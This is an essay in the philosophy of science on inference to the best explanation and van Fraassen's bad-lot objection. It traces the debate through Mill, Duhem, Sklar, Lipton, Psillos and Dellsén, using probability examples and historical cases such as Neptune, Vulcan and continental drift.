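# Unconceived alternatives and the bad-lot objection to choosing the best available hypothesis

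## Choosing the best available hypothesis

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) means believing a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any available competitor. Doctors reach diagnoses this way, and physicists argue this way for the existence of particles that nobody can see. The weakness of IBE is that it compares only hypotheses that someone has thought of, so the best of them may still be false because the true explanation has not occurred to anyone. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen objected that the winning hypothesis may be the best of a bad lot. Kyle Stanford, also a philosopher of science, argued from the history of science that researchers have regularly failed to think of serious alternatives.

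Weisberg (2009) gives an everyday example in *Locating IBE in the Bayesian Framework*. Someone comes home to an open front door and a broken lock. The furniture is overturned, the contents of the shelves are on the floor, and the valuables are gone. One explanation is that a burglar broke in and made the mess in a hurry.

Most people would believe this at once, but the inference takes three steps. First, the householder assembles candidate explanations. Weisberg names only the burglar, but a housemate might have faked a break-in for the insurance money, or a relative without a key might have forced the door. She then ranks the candidates. A relative is unlikely to have emptied the shelves, and the fraud requires a dishonest housemate and a policy worth claiming on, so the burglar ranks first. Finally, she believes the top-ranked explanation and reports a burglary to the police. *Abductive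 Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén 2024) describes accounts on which scientists similarly generate hypotheses, compare them and accept one.

Philosophers disagree about whether the first step is part of the inference. Carl Hempel held that there could be rational rules only for testing hypotheses, not for coming up with them. One clear advantage of including the step is that it shows where mistakes can enter. The set of hypotheses actually available for comparison is called the lot. If the housemate did fake the break-in, the true hypothesis was in the householder's lot, and she made a ranking error by placing another above it. But if police officers with a warrant for the flat next door forced the wrong door, searched the rooms and took the valuables as evidence, her lot was missing the true hypothesis, because she never thought of it. Comparing the three hypotheses she did consider, however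 carefully, will not lead her to it.

The first step limits how often the winner is true. If exactly one hypothesis is true, the chance that the winner is true equals the chance that the lot contains the truth, multiplied by the chance that the ranking puts the truth first when the lot contains it. Someone who ranks the truth first 95% of the time when it is in the lot, but whose lots contain it only half the time, ends up with a true belief 47.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.5).

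### The rule and its standards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) ("abduction" is another name for IBE) gives the textbook rule, which comes to this:

- E is the evidence.
- Of the candidate explanations H1, …, Hn, hypothesis H explains E best.
- So H is true.

The premise in the second line only compares H with the other hypotheses on a list, but the conclusion in the third line is an unqualified claim about the world.

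"Best" has to mean more than fitting the evidence, since several hypotheses usually do that. For example, two theories can explain why a flame goes out in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier held that burning things combine with oxygen, which a vacuum lacks. The older theory was that burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, and a vacuum has no air to receive it. To choose between them, scientists usually look to scope (how much a hypothesis explains), simplicity, and fit with background knowledge. Lavoisier defended his theory because it explained the phenomena "with an astonishing simplicity". Charles Darwin appealed to scope when he listed the large classes of facts that natural selection explains.

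Nobody understands these standards especially well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes greatly overestimated the probability of simpler explanations. Tulodziecki argues in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* that in real scientific controversies the standards seldom settle much by themselves, because every serious competing hypothesis already meets them. Even if someone solved these problems with ranking hypotheses, the worry about missing candidates would remain.

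### Elimination

Gilbert Harman, who gave IBE its name in 1965, wrote that one must be able to reject the alternative hypotheses before drawing the conclusion. IBE is therefore a form of eliminative inference, in which one accepts a hypothesis after ruling out or outranking all the considered competitors. In the passage that Dellsén quotes, Harman requires the winner to explain the evidence better than "any other hypothesis" would, but Dellsén's gloss covers only the competing theories that one has considered. Nobody could check Harman's premise as he worded it, because that would mean surveying hypotheses that no one has formulated. Dellsén's narrower premise is easy to check, but it supports much less.

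Eliminating every hypothesis but one proves the remaining hypothesis when the list is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If the shopper bought some of each, there are four possibilities: one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. If the shopper also bought more oranges than apples, the answer must be four oranges and two apples, because the list includes every possibility and the other three are ruled out.

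J. J. Thomson had no such list when he argued for what physicists now call the electron. Cathode rays carry negative charge, and electric and magnetic forces deflect them as they would deflect negatively charged particles. Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays consist of such particles. He was right, but how strongly such a remark supports a conclusion depends on how well the scientist searched for alternatives.

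The position with the most at stake is scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, including in their claims about unobservable things such as electrons. Tulodziecki explains that realists and their opponents both take talk of Higgs bosons literally but disagree about whether the evidence justifies believing it. Realists use IBE to defend such beliefs because simpler methods are inadequate. Francis Bacon, for example, took heat to be the motion of tiny parts of a body, but he could not have established this by observing that heat and such motion go together, since the parts were too small to see. Realists also use IBE in a more general argument, that the approximate truth of scientific theories best explains their success. A flaw in IBE would therefore weaken both the case for particular theories and the general case for believing scientific theories.

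The objection would affect more than realism. Dellsén points out in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that the same flaw would affect inferences about ordinary observable objects and philosophers' habit of recommending a theory because it explains more than its current competitors.

Two episodes in astronomy illustrate this flaw. Early in the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier separately proposed an eighth planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also had an anomaly, and in 1859 Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. His reasoning was no worse than before, but Vulcan does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, explains Mercury's orbit without an extra planet,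 but it was not among the hypotheses anyone was considering in 1859. This pair of cases shows that the error happens, but not how often.

### Two kinds of rival

Some theories have rivals that no possible evidence could distinguish from them. Newton realised that his mechanics yields the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Philosophers call such theories empirically equivalent, and it is possible to construct an equivalent rival to any theory T. One rival is the claim that everything T implies about observable events is true but T itself is false. Another is that powerful beings manipulate our experience so that T appears true. Andre Kukla offered recipes like these in 1996. Stanford responds that they only repeat Descartes's doubt about a deceiving demon, which applies to belief in rocks and trees as much as to belief in electrons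 and so raises no special problem for science.

Other rivals are tied with a theory only on present evidence, and new observations could favor one over the other. The wave and particle theories of light were in this position for much of their history. The arguments about bad lots and unconceived alternatives need only temporary ties like these, between theories that working scientists would treat as real possibilities. A serious rival is a competitor that scientists would treat this way, unlike the demon. An unconceived alternative is a serious rival that nobody has yet thought of and that present evidence supports about as well as the accepted theory.

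Scientists can wait for more data to break a temporary tie between hypotheses, but the problem is serious if they face a new tie each time they decide what to believe. In curve-fitting, for example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others, so new data can eliminate any particular rival without eliminating all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists rarely arrive at fundamental theories by fitting curves, so the example shows nothing directly about physics or biology. Kyle Stanford calls the corresponding problem in science recurrent transient underdetermination, and only evidence about actual science can settle whether it occurs.

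Tulodziecki doubts that distinguishing temporary from permanent ties helps much. A theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about instruments, and defenders of a losing theory can keep adjusting these until the theories are tied again. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin had used the same fact in 1991 to argue the other way, that theories whose predictions all match today may make different predictions later because auxiliary assumptions change. Both points are fair, but they matter little here, because all that matters is whether an equally supported serious rival exists when someone decides whether to believe the theory.

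The distinction between empirical equivalents and unconceived alternatives changes what one can reasonably ask of a critic. To those who claim that every theory has empirical equivalents, Philip Kitcher replied, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". That is a sensible reply to someone who insists that equivalents exist but cannot produce any. Nobody could meet the same demand for an unconceived alternative, since to produce one is to conceive it. The evidence for such alternatives has to be indirect and concern how good people are at finding the candidates that exist.

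### Mill, Duhem and Sklar

John Stuart Mill raised this worry long before it had its current names. In *A System of Logic*, he discussed the ether, an elastic medium whose vibrations many physicists then identified with light. Mill would not accept the ether merely because it accounted for the known phenomena. He wrote that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for the same phenomena tolerably well, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles them. William Whewell, the leading historian of science of the day, answered that he knew of no case where two conflicting hypotheses both did this for numerous and complicated phenomena. Mill replied that Whewell himself had described how Descartes's followers kept modifying Descartes's theory that whirling vortices carry the planets, until it agreed with Newton's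 theory on all the facts they were considering.

Mill did allow an exception. When Newton worked out the force that holds the planets in their orbits, established facts had already narrowed the options to the possible directions of the force and the possible numerical relations between force and distance. No two of these options led to the same results. Mill thought that agreement with the facts amounts to proof in that situation, which is also the situation of the shopper with the apples and oranges.

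Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, raised the problem in 1906 when discussing an experiment by Léon Foucault. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light is faster in air, and François Arago took such a result to prove that light is a wave. Duhem's best-known objection is that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. He then set that objection aside and raised another. In geometry, refuting one of two contradictory theorems proves the other, because there is no third possibility. Light may be a swarm of projectiles or a vibration in a medium, Duhem wrote, but "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" He argued that physicists are never sure they have listed every hypothesis, so refuting the particle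 theory would not prove the wave theory.

Duhem's answer was James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which treats light as a periodic electrical disturbance. The example is imperfect because Maxwell's light is still a wave, so Arago's defenders could have called the new theory a version of the old one. Quantum physics suits Duhem's question better because it treats light as neither a classical wave nor a swarm of Newton's projectiles.

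According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, the problem of unconceived alternatives goes back to a 1975 paper by Lawrence Sklar, and Stanford revived it in 2001. Sklar held that any theory has incompatible alternatives that scientists could not rationally rank below it on present evidence, whether they judged by plausibility, economy or inductive support. He called the predicament transient because new data might end it. The title of his 1981 paper, "Do Unborn Hypotheses Have Rights?", asks whether a hypothesis that nobody has formulated should count for anything when people decide what to believe now, a question Mill and Duhem had left vague.

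Van Fraassen and Stanford object to different steps of the inference. Van Fraassen is willing to grant that the ranking is flawless, but objects to the third step because ranking first gives no reason to believe a hypothesis unless there is also reason to think the lot contains the truth. Stanford objects to the first step, with evidence that scientists' lots have repeatedly lacked the theories that were later accepted. The first two steps are both open to question when a computer program searches a language model's internal features for the one that tracks truth and picks the most coherent candidate. The right feature may be missing from the lot, or it may be included but rank below a more prominent one.

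## Van Fraassen's objection: the best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's objection to IBE appears in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), a book about laws of nature, as part of a reply to the philosopher David Armstrong. Armstrong believed in laws of nature because he thought they best explain the regularities we observe. He defended this kind of inference by saying it is part of what "rational" means, and asked, "If making such an inference is not rational, what is?"

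Van Fraassen objects to treating inference to the best explanation (IBE) as a rule by which the evidence alone determines what everyone should believe. He does not think people are irrational when they come to believe something because it explains a lot.

### The argument

The core of the argument takes up about a page and comes to this:

1. IBE selects the best of the hypotheses that people have actually formulated.
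2. To believe a hypothesis is at least to consider it more likely true than not.
3. The best hypothesis in a lot is more likely true than not only if the lot is more likely than not to contain the truth.
4. Ranking the hypotheses in a lot does not show how likely the lot is to contain the truth.
5. So ranking them does not, by itself, justify believing the winner.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody can compare existing theories with "those no one has proposed". The second sets a low bar, since most people would want much better than even odds before saying they believe something. Anyone with a stricter standard needs a set of theories that is even more likely to include the true one. The third premise follows from the mathematics of probability.

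Defenders of IBE mostly attack the fourth premise. Peter Lipton, for example, argued that people cannot rank hypotheses well unless they are also good at thinking of true ones. Van Fraassen grants that we compare hypotheses by weighing evidence, but he denies that the step from "better than its rivals" to "probably true" is also a matter of weighing evidence. He calls this step ampliative because it adds something the comparison did not contain.

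The argument does not depend on how scientists rank hypotheses. Dellsén takes van Fraassen to grant that scientists generally rank one hypothesis above another when their total evidence supports it more. Even with this generous concession, the higher-ranked hypothesis may not be closer to the truth, because evidence can be misleading.

### The arithmetic

Let H1 be the top-ranked hypothesis and let L be the claim that the lot contains the truth. As before, the chance of being right is the product of two factors:

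P(H1) = P(L) × P(H1 | L),

where P(H1 | L) is the probability of H1 on the assumption that some member of the lot is true. A ranking shows how probability is divided inside the lot, so it bears on P(H1 | L) and leaves P(L) open.

Suppose that H1 has a probability of 0.7 if the truth is in the lot, and its rivals in the lot share the other 0.3. If the lot has a 0.6 chance of containing the truth, then H1's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Its stated rivals have 0.18 between them, and the remaining 0.40 belongs to hypotheses that nobody has stated. H1 is more than twice as probable as all its stated rivals together, but it is still more likely to be false than true.

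H1 has 0.7 of the probability inside the lot, so its overall probability exceeds 0.5 only if the lot's chance of containing the truth exceeds 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. A more decisive ranking lowers this threshold. If H1 had 0.9 of the probability inside the lot, the threshold would be about 0.56. But even if H1 had all of it, the threshold would still be 0.5, so no ranking can make the winner worth believing unless the lot is more likely than not to contain the truth. This is the condition in the third premise.

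Even when a lot probably contains the true hypothesis, the best hypothesis in it may be improbable. Van Fraassen imagines a race in which one of the first six horses will probably win, and horse No. 1 is the best of them. He would not predict a win for No. 1, since its own chance may be low. For example, if there is a 0.9 chance that one of the six will win, and No. 1 has 0.3 of that chance, its own chance is 0.27. He then imagines looking away and hearing a cheer at the end of the race. His best explanation is that No. 1 has just won, but he is no more ready to believe it than before. Van Fraassen concludes that people often decline to apply IBE even when they trust the lot, so they cannot be following it as a rule.

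### The vanished cheese

In *The Scientific Image*, an earlier book from 1980, van Fraassen described hearing scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet at midnight, and finding that his cheese had disappeared. He inferred that a mouse had moved in. Dellsén changes the example by taking the mouse out of the lot, which leaves three hypotheses:

- Someone is conducting an elaborate prank.
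- The listener is hallucinating and losing her memory at the same time.
- The cheese has come to life and is roaming the walls.

The prank is the best of these three hypotheses. Both premises of IBE are then true, because the noises and the missing cheese are real and the prank explains them better than the other two do. The conclusion is still very improbable. If the lot has only a 0.02 chance of containing the truth, and the prank has a 0.95 chance of being true given that the lot contains the truth, then the prank's probability is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019.

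The listener also has excellent reasons to believe both premises, since she heard the noises herself and knows which explanations she has considered. Dellsén argues that these reasons give her almost no reason to believe the prank explanation.

The example is a little too easy, because every reader knows about mice and sees at once which hypothesis is missing. The listener might also become suspicious because her best idea is so far-fetched. Scientists do not usually get this warning. Leverrier's hypothesis of the planet Vulcan, for example, was sensible.

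### What the objection does not claim

Taken by itself, the objection points only to a possibility, as Dellsén notes in his later book. It does not show that any particular lot is bad, and some lots are clearly good, such as the shopper's complete list of apples and oranges. Van Fraassen accepts that someone who already thinks the truth is probably among certain alternatives, and wants to choose one, will choose the best. But he objects that IBE cannot supply that initial opinion, so it cannot be the foundation of rational belief.

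Critics have often taken van Fraassen to claim more. Stathis Psillos, a prominent defender of scientific realism, argued in 1996 that the objection rests on the premise that the truth is more likely to lie among hypotheses nobody has thought of. He also complained that van Fraassen was asking defenders of IBE to rule out any possibility of error. In *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, reply that these two complaints conflict. If van Fraassen had claimed that the truth is probably outside the lot, a defender of IBE would only need to argue that this is unlikely, not that it is impossible.

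Van Fraassen wrote only that the selected theory "may well be the best of a bad lot". That is enough for his objection, because anyone who infers that the theory is true needs a reason to think that the truth is among the hypotheses considered, even if critics have no reason to think that it isn't.

Ladyman and colleagues also give a version of the argument that concedes even more to IBE. Even if the best of all possible explanations is generally true, people can choose only from the explanations they have come up with. They therefore need the further premise that none of the explanations they have missed is as good as the best one they have, and IBE does not provide it.

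Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, still adopts the stronger reading. He takes the objection to assume that the truth is always more likely to be outside the lot, because a vast number of logically possible hypotheses explain any body of data and people consider only a few. He argues that van Fraassen confuses the standard of rationality for an ideal reasoner, who knows every possible hypothesis, with the standard for actual people, who can rationally accept the most likely hypothesis that anyone has formulated.

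Shaffer's criticism does not apply to the argument that Ladyman and colleagues defend, because that argument does not need the assumption he attributes to it. The assumption is also doubtful, since the number of unconsidered hypotheses does not determine their total probability. Infinitely many far-fetched hypotheses could have a total probability of 0.01. Shaffer's standard for actual people is also too lenient. With a probability of 0.42, H1 is by far the most likely formulated hypothesis, but anyone who believes it is probably mistaken.

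Van Fraassen made a stronger claim a few pages after the bad-lot argument. He supposed that many theories, most of them never formulated, explain the evidence at least as well as the best current theory. These theories contradict one another, so most are false. He argued that if we know nothing else that sets the current theory apart, we should treat it as a random member of this mostly false class, which makes it very improbable. Armstrong thought he was "having a bit of fun". Van Fraassen admitted that he thought he knew what was wrong with the argument, but he maintained that it worked against IBE on IBE's own terms. Ladyman and colleagues concede that he "overplays his hand" in claiming that all these rivals exist. The bad-lot argument does not rely on this claim.

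### Having to choose

Van Fraassen expected defenders of IBE to reply in one of three ways. They could weaken the rule so that explaining the evidence well only makes a hypothesis more probable, a reply he calls retrenchment. They could say that people have to choose from the hypotheses they have. Or they could say that people have a natural gift for thinking of the right ones.

Van Fraassen uses the legal term *force majeure*, which means circumstances beyond anyone's control, for the plea that people have to choose. He answers that circumstances can force people to act on the best available option but not to believe that it is a good one. He borrows an example from William James, in which a walker in the mountains must either jump over a crevasse or spend the night in the cold. If she thinks that jumping gives her a 5% chance of survival and staying gives her 2%, she should jump, but she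 should also expect to die.

In another of his examples, a princess must open one of several doors, with tigers behind all but one. If there are ten doors, her choice shows only that she gave her door at least a one in ten chance of being safe. If there might be a tiger behind every door, her choice does not show even that. This last case is the closest to a bad lot, because there may be no safe door to choose.

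Scientists face a forced choice when they stake their careers on a theory. Van Fraassen asks whether a scientist would feel that her life had been wasted if the theory turned out to be false. If so, she must think that Descartes and Newton wasted theirs. But she may be satisfied to have contributed to progress, perhaps by finding the limits of her original theory or discovering a phenomenon that every later theory has to account for. In that case, her choice of theory does not show that she believes it.

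This answer seems right, and it means IBE is still useful. A scientist who must work on some theory can sensibly start with the best one available. But realists need more, because they want to justify believing the theory.

### A gift for the right hypotheses

Van Fraassen calls the remaining reply privilege. It holds that human beings are naturally disposed to think of the right range of hypotheses. If this were true, the lot they choose from would usually contain the truth, which would close the gap in the argument. He considers two reasons for believing that people have this disposition.

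One reason is that human minds evolved by adapting to the world, so their guesses about it may tend to be good. Van Fraassen replies that natural selection acts on past success, while the success of a new theory lies in the future. He compares new theories to the moths of industrial England, whose population became darker because light moths were more vulnerable, not because the moths had begun to produce more dark offspring. In the same way, the elimination of bad ideas in the past does not make the next new idea more likely to be true.

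This reply is more convincing for hypotheses about quarks than for hypotheses about mice. Our ancestors had to guess what was rustling in the grass, and we may well have inherited some skill at such guesses. That would help to explain why the hypotheses we consider in everyday life often include a true one. The explanation doesn't extend to subatomic particles, because guessing correctly about them didn't help our ancestors survive.

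The other reason is theological and comes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. He suggested that if God made humans in his image, it is reasonable to believe they are specially adapted to hit on the truth when they guess at explanations. Van Fraassen replies that God might have given people the ability to see what matters in his eyes, such as the difference between love and lust, without extending it to "demons, quarks, or universals". He concludes that privilege is a consistent position but that neither argument supports it. He adds that it conflicts with empiricism, which he defines as the view that experience is our only source of information, so that an inborn expectation can be right only by luck.

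Psillos defended a more modest kind of privilege, which comes from background knowledge rather than an inborn gift. He argued that scientists already accept many theories when they form hypotheses, and that this knowledge rules out most of the possible candidates, so the truth may be on the short list that remains.

Background theories can shorten a list of hypotheses in this way, but this helps only if the hypotheses they exclude are false. Leverrier wrongly inferred that Vulcan existed because Newton's theory excluded the correct explanation of Mercury's orbit. Psillos conceded that his appeal to background knowledge seems to beg the question, since the usual arguments for believing that accepted theories are true rely on IBE. He thought he could make the appeal anyway, because van Fraassen also had to rely on background knowledge.

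### Psillos's charge against constructive empiricism

Van Fraassen's view, constructive empiricism, is the main alternative to realism in this debate. It holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things are all true, including claims about things nobody has observed yet. To accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate, and a scientist can do this without believing its claims about unobservable things such as electrons.

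Psillos argued that the bad-lot objection applies to this view too. Scientists who choose the theory most likely to be empirically adequate are still choosing from the theories they have, and the adequate one may be among those nobody has thought of. If the empiricist answers by appealing to background knowledge, the realist can do the same. The two sides would then disagree only about how much privilege scientists have.

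Ladyman and colleagues reply first that Psillos was wrong to speak of "the real empirically adequate theory", as if there were only one. If a true theory has indefinitely many rivals that agree with it about everything observable, then all of them are empirically adequate. Bohm's mechanics and elementary quantum mechanics, for example, make the same predictions. The realist therefore needs much more privilege than the empiricist, because the realist's lot must contain the true theory rather than any one of the adequate ones.

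This reply is weaker than it may seem. Every true theory is empirically adequate, so a set of theories is at least as likely to contain an adequate theory as a true one. How much more likely depends on whether people think of the theories that are adequate but false, and the chance could still be below one half. Newton's theory was empirically inadequate as well as false, because it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, which astronomers can observe. A rival that future observations would favor over the current theory threatens the empiricist's belief that the current theory is adequate as well as the realist's belief that it is true.

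Ladyman and colleagues' better reply is that van Fraassen never promised to justify beliefs about empirical adequacy. He compares two views of rationality to two legal systems. Prussian law, as he describes it, forbids everything it does not specifically allow, while English law allows everything it does not forbid. Van Fraassen takes the English view, on which people may rationally believe anything that they are not rationally compelled to disbelieve. They may believe that a theory is empirically adequate, or even that it is true. He rejects only the claim that the theory's explanatory success obliges them to believe it is true. He sees no reason to take the extra risk of that belief, because a theory's truth implies nothing more about what anyone will observe than its empirical adequacy does.

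Psillos had also assumed that van Fraassen rejects IBE only for unobservable things and accepts it for observable things like mice. The original mouse example seemed to support this reading, and Ladyman and colleagues admit that some passages in *The Scientific Image* are ambiguous or even misleading. They explain that the example was meant only to show that inferences about mice cannot reveal whether people who use IBE infer that a hypothesis is true or just that it is empirically adequate. Because a mouse is observable, "there is a mouse" and "everything observable is as if there is a mouse" are equivalent. The bad-lot objection itself applies to hypotheses about both observable and unobservable things.

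According to Ladyman and colleagues, van Fraassen accepts the degree of scepticism that follows from rejecting IBE in general. He still holds that people can see the truth about trees, animals, clouds and rivers in immediate experience. His position is therefore consistent, and Psillos's charge does not refute it. Even if it did, that would not rescue IBE, because showing that empiricists also need a reason to trust their lots does not give realists one. But three of the four co-authors thought the position might leave philosophers' belief in a world of ordinary objects without any justification, and that this could be a serious problem for constructive empiricism.

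## Arguments that the objection fails

Some philosophers respond to the bad-lot objection by revising IBE, for example by requiring the winning explanation to be good in its own right as well as better than its rivals. Others think IBE needs no revision because van Fraassen's objection is mistaken. Dellsén calls this second kind of response "reactionary" and argues that the best-known examples fail.

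Two of these arguments come from Lipton's (1993) *Is the Best Good Enough?*, which splits the objection into two premises. The ranking premise is that, among the theories they have thought of, scientists always rank a more probable theory above a less probable one, and will probably rank the truth first if it is among them. The no-privilege premise is that scientists have no reason to suppose the truth is among those theories. If both premises hold, scientists can know which of their theories is most likely without knowing how likely it is. Lipton compares this to knowing only that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain, which is no reason to believe he will win the Olympics.

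A defender of science could accept this and say that science still makes progress, because each new theory is more likely to be true than the one it replaces. Lipton thinks this concedes too much. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug. Researchers also need such estimates when they decide whether to develop the best current theory or look for a better one. Lipton therefore tries to show that anyone who can rank theories reliably can also tell whether the best one is probably true.

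### A theory and its negation

If scientists knew that they had listed every possible theory, they would know that the truth was on the list. Lipton considers this hopeless as a general solution, but some fields come closer to it than others. Quinn (2016), in *Phylogenetic inference to the best explanation and the bad lot argument*, defends IBE in biological systematics, the study of how species are related, where the assumption that species share common ancestors generates the candidate hypotheses. For example, if three species descend from one ancestor and lineages always split in two, there are only three possible family trees, one for each pair that could be the closest relatives. The list is complete only if the assumption is true, so biologists need independent reasons for believing in common descent, and they have many. Most sciences have no comparable way to generate a complete list.

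Lipton points out that a theory and its negation cover every possibility. For example, either all planets move in ellipses or some do not. If scientists are reliable at ranking theories, they can rank a theory against its negation, and whichever comes first is probably true. They can do this without thinking of any other theories.

In the earlier example, H1 had a probability of 0.42, so its negation had a probability of 0.58, most of which belonged to hypotheses that nobody has stated. Ranking H1 against its negation therefore requires knowing more than how the stated hypotheses rank against one another, and this argument assumes that knowledge.

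Lipton expected critics to say that they had granted only the ability to rank contraries, such as the burglar and the dishonest housemate. Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. A theory and its negation are contradictories, which means that exactly one of them is true. He argued that critics cannot grant the ability to rank contraries without also granting the ability to rank contradictories. Suppose scientists want to rank a theory T1 against its negation, not-T1:

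- They might find a theory T2 that is incompatible with T1 and ranks above it. Since T2 entails not-T1, not-T1 is at least as probable as T2. So not-T1 ranks above T1.
- They might instead find a theory T3 that is incompatible with not-T1 and ranks above it. Since T3 entails T1, T1 is at least as probable as T3. So T1 ranks above not-T1.

In both cases the scientists compare only contraries, but they end up with a ranking of contradictories.

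Dellsén first replies to the simple version of the argument, in which scientists compare a theory directly with its negation. The claim that no burglar broke in rules out one explanation of the broken lock but provides no other, so it automatically ranks last when judged by how well it explains the evidence. The same is true of the negation of any other explanation, however far-fetched. The householder would therefore have to believe both that a burglar broke in and that the housemate faked the break-in, because each hypothesis explains the evidence better than its negation does.

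Dellsén then argues that T2 and T3 do not help. Finding T2, a better theory, shows only that T1 is probably false. He imagines a detective who worries that her main suspect is merely the best of a bad lot. If she finds a more plausible suspect, she can stop worrying about the old one, but she now has the same worry about the new one.

T3 would be more useful, because it would support the theory currently ranked best. But since T3 entails T1, it is T1 plus a further claim. If T1 is that a burglar broke in, T3 might be that a burglar broke in between two and three o'clock. Adding a time will not make the comparison any easier for a householder who cannot compare "a burglar broke in" with "no burglar broke in".

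Lipton could answer that his ranking premise is about how probable theories are, and a negation has a probability even if it explains nothing. If the householder gives a burglary between two and three o'clock a probability of 0.3 and "no burglar broke in" a probability of 0.1, it follows that a burglar probably broke in. But the 0.1 has to cover every alternative to a burglar, including those she has not thought of, such as police officers forcing the wrong door. She can arrive at that number only by estimating how likely she is to have missed the truth, and she cannot learn that by comparing her three explanations. So Lipton's first argument fails on either reading. If people rank by explanatory quality, every explanation beats its negation, and if they rank by probability, they need an estimate that the ranking does not provide.

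Lipton is right that scientists judge whether an entity exists or whether one thing causes another. Dellsén allows that a theory and its negation might sometimes both explain the evidence, though he cannot think of a plausible example. A randomised drug trial is close to being one. If the drug does nothing, the two groups of patients should recover at similar rates apart from chance, so researchers can calculate how surprising a large difference would be. But they can do this because they assigned patients at random, which leaves few other explanations for a large difference. Leverrier's judgement that a planet existed was also a choice between a theory and its negation, but he had no experiment that narrowed the options in this way.

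A critic could also let scientists rank theories against their negations but insist that the negation is almost always more likely. "Some planets do not move in ellipses" is a boring claim, but it can be true in many more ways than "All planets move in ellipses", and it is in fact true because the planets pull one another slightly off course. Lipton answers that the objection then becomes the less interesting claim that scientists seldom think of interesting truths. He adds that scientists often rank an interesting claim above its boring negation. If their rankings are reliable, they have found interesting truths. If not, the critic has withdrawn the concession that scientists rank theories reliably. The objection was striking because it claimed that even scientists who rank theories very well have no reason to believe the one they rank highest.

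He is right that this is a different objection, but a less interesting objection may still be correct. Stanford defends a very similar claim using historical evidence.

### Background theories

Lipton's second argument is better. He observes that scientists always rank new theories with the help of theories they already accept. These background theories affect how scientists understand their instruments, describe their data, and judge a new theory's plausibility before testing it. If most of the background theories were badly wrong, scientists would often rank false theories above true ones. So if their rankings are reliable, most of their background theories must be at least approximately true.

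But scientists once had to think of each background theory and rank it above its rivals. If most of these theories are approximately true, scientists must be good at thinking of approximately true theories. Lipton concludes that the objection's two premises are inconsistent, because nobody can be good at ranking theories without also being good at coming up with them.

Lipton argues that supposing scientists are only moderately reliable at ranking theories would not save the objection. He imagines two isolated scientific communities that have always been equally skilled at ranking. One was lucky enough to think of true theories, while the other thought only of wildly false ones. Each community then uses its accepted theories to judge new ones. Lipton thinks it is clear that the unlucky community will rank less reliably from then on, so even moderate reliability depends on having thought of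 some true theories.

Dellsén first objects that Lipton's argument assumes scientists used IBE to arrive at their background theories. Van Fraassen would probably reject that assumption, because he thinks philosophers invented IBE and that it doesn't describe how scientists reason. The objection is weak, because Lipton's argument requires little more than that someone must think of a theory before anyone can accept it. Some background beliefs come from simple observation, but a theory of how lenses bend light meets this requirement, whatever method scientists use to choose it.

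Dellsén's main objection is that "reliable" can mean two things. It could mean that scientists generally rank theories by how well their total evidence supports them, which is all van Fraassen granted, or that they generally rank theories by how close the theories are to the truth.

Dellsén uses continental drift to show that scientists can weigh their evidence well and still rank theories wrongly. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, while most geologists thought they had always been roughly where they are now. (Dellsén places the episode in the early nineteenth century, but this slip does not affect his argument.) The evidence at the time arguably favored fixed continents, partly because it indicated that continents could not move as fast as Wegener's theory required. In the 1950s and 1960s, new oceanographic technology helped tip the evidence toward plate tectonics,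 a descendant of Wegener's theory. If plate tectonics is roughly right, the earlier geologists made a ranking error, because the better theory was in their lot and they placed it second.

If being reliable means following the evidence, scientists can be reliable even when their background theories are badly wrong, so Lipton cannot infer from their reliability that those theories are true. Dellsén compares such scientists to a logician who reasons correctly from false premises. If it means ranking theories by how close they are to the truth, Lipton can infer that the background theories are mostly true, but a critic has no reason to grant that scientists are reliable in this sense.

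The same ambiguity arises with the two communities. They are equally reliable at following their evidence, but only the lucky community is likely to rank the true hypothesis first. Lipton is therefore correct about one kind of reliability, but van Fraassen conceded the other.

Wray (2008) had already argued in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti-realism* that the inconsistency disappears once one understands what critics of realism mean by calling scientists reliable. Wray notes that Larry Laudan accepted that scientists' methods are generally reliable but was sceptical about the truth of their theories.

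Dellsén is less convincing when he says that scientists would need direct insight into the truth to rank theories by their closeness to it. He defines reliable rankers as people who *generally* get the order right, and someone can do that by following evidence that is usually not misleading. A doctor's diagnoses may be mostly correct even though she relies entirely on test results. The mistake about continental drift is a single case, so it does not show that scientists usually get the order wrong. Dellsén's reply still succeeds, because Lipton set out to show that the critic's own premises are inconsistent, so he needs a premise that the critic actually accepts.

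Lipton argues that a critic who denies that scientists can reliably rank theories becomes an ordinary sceptic about induction, like David Hume, who argued that past experience doesn't justify any prediction. But a critic can deny that scientists reliably rank the true theory first and still hold that evidence really supports some theories more than others and that scientists are good at telling which.

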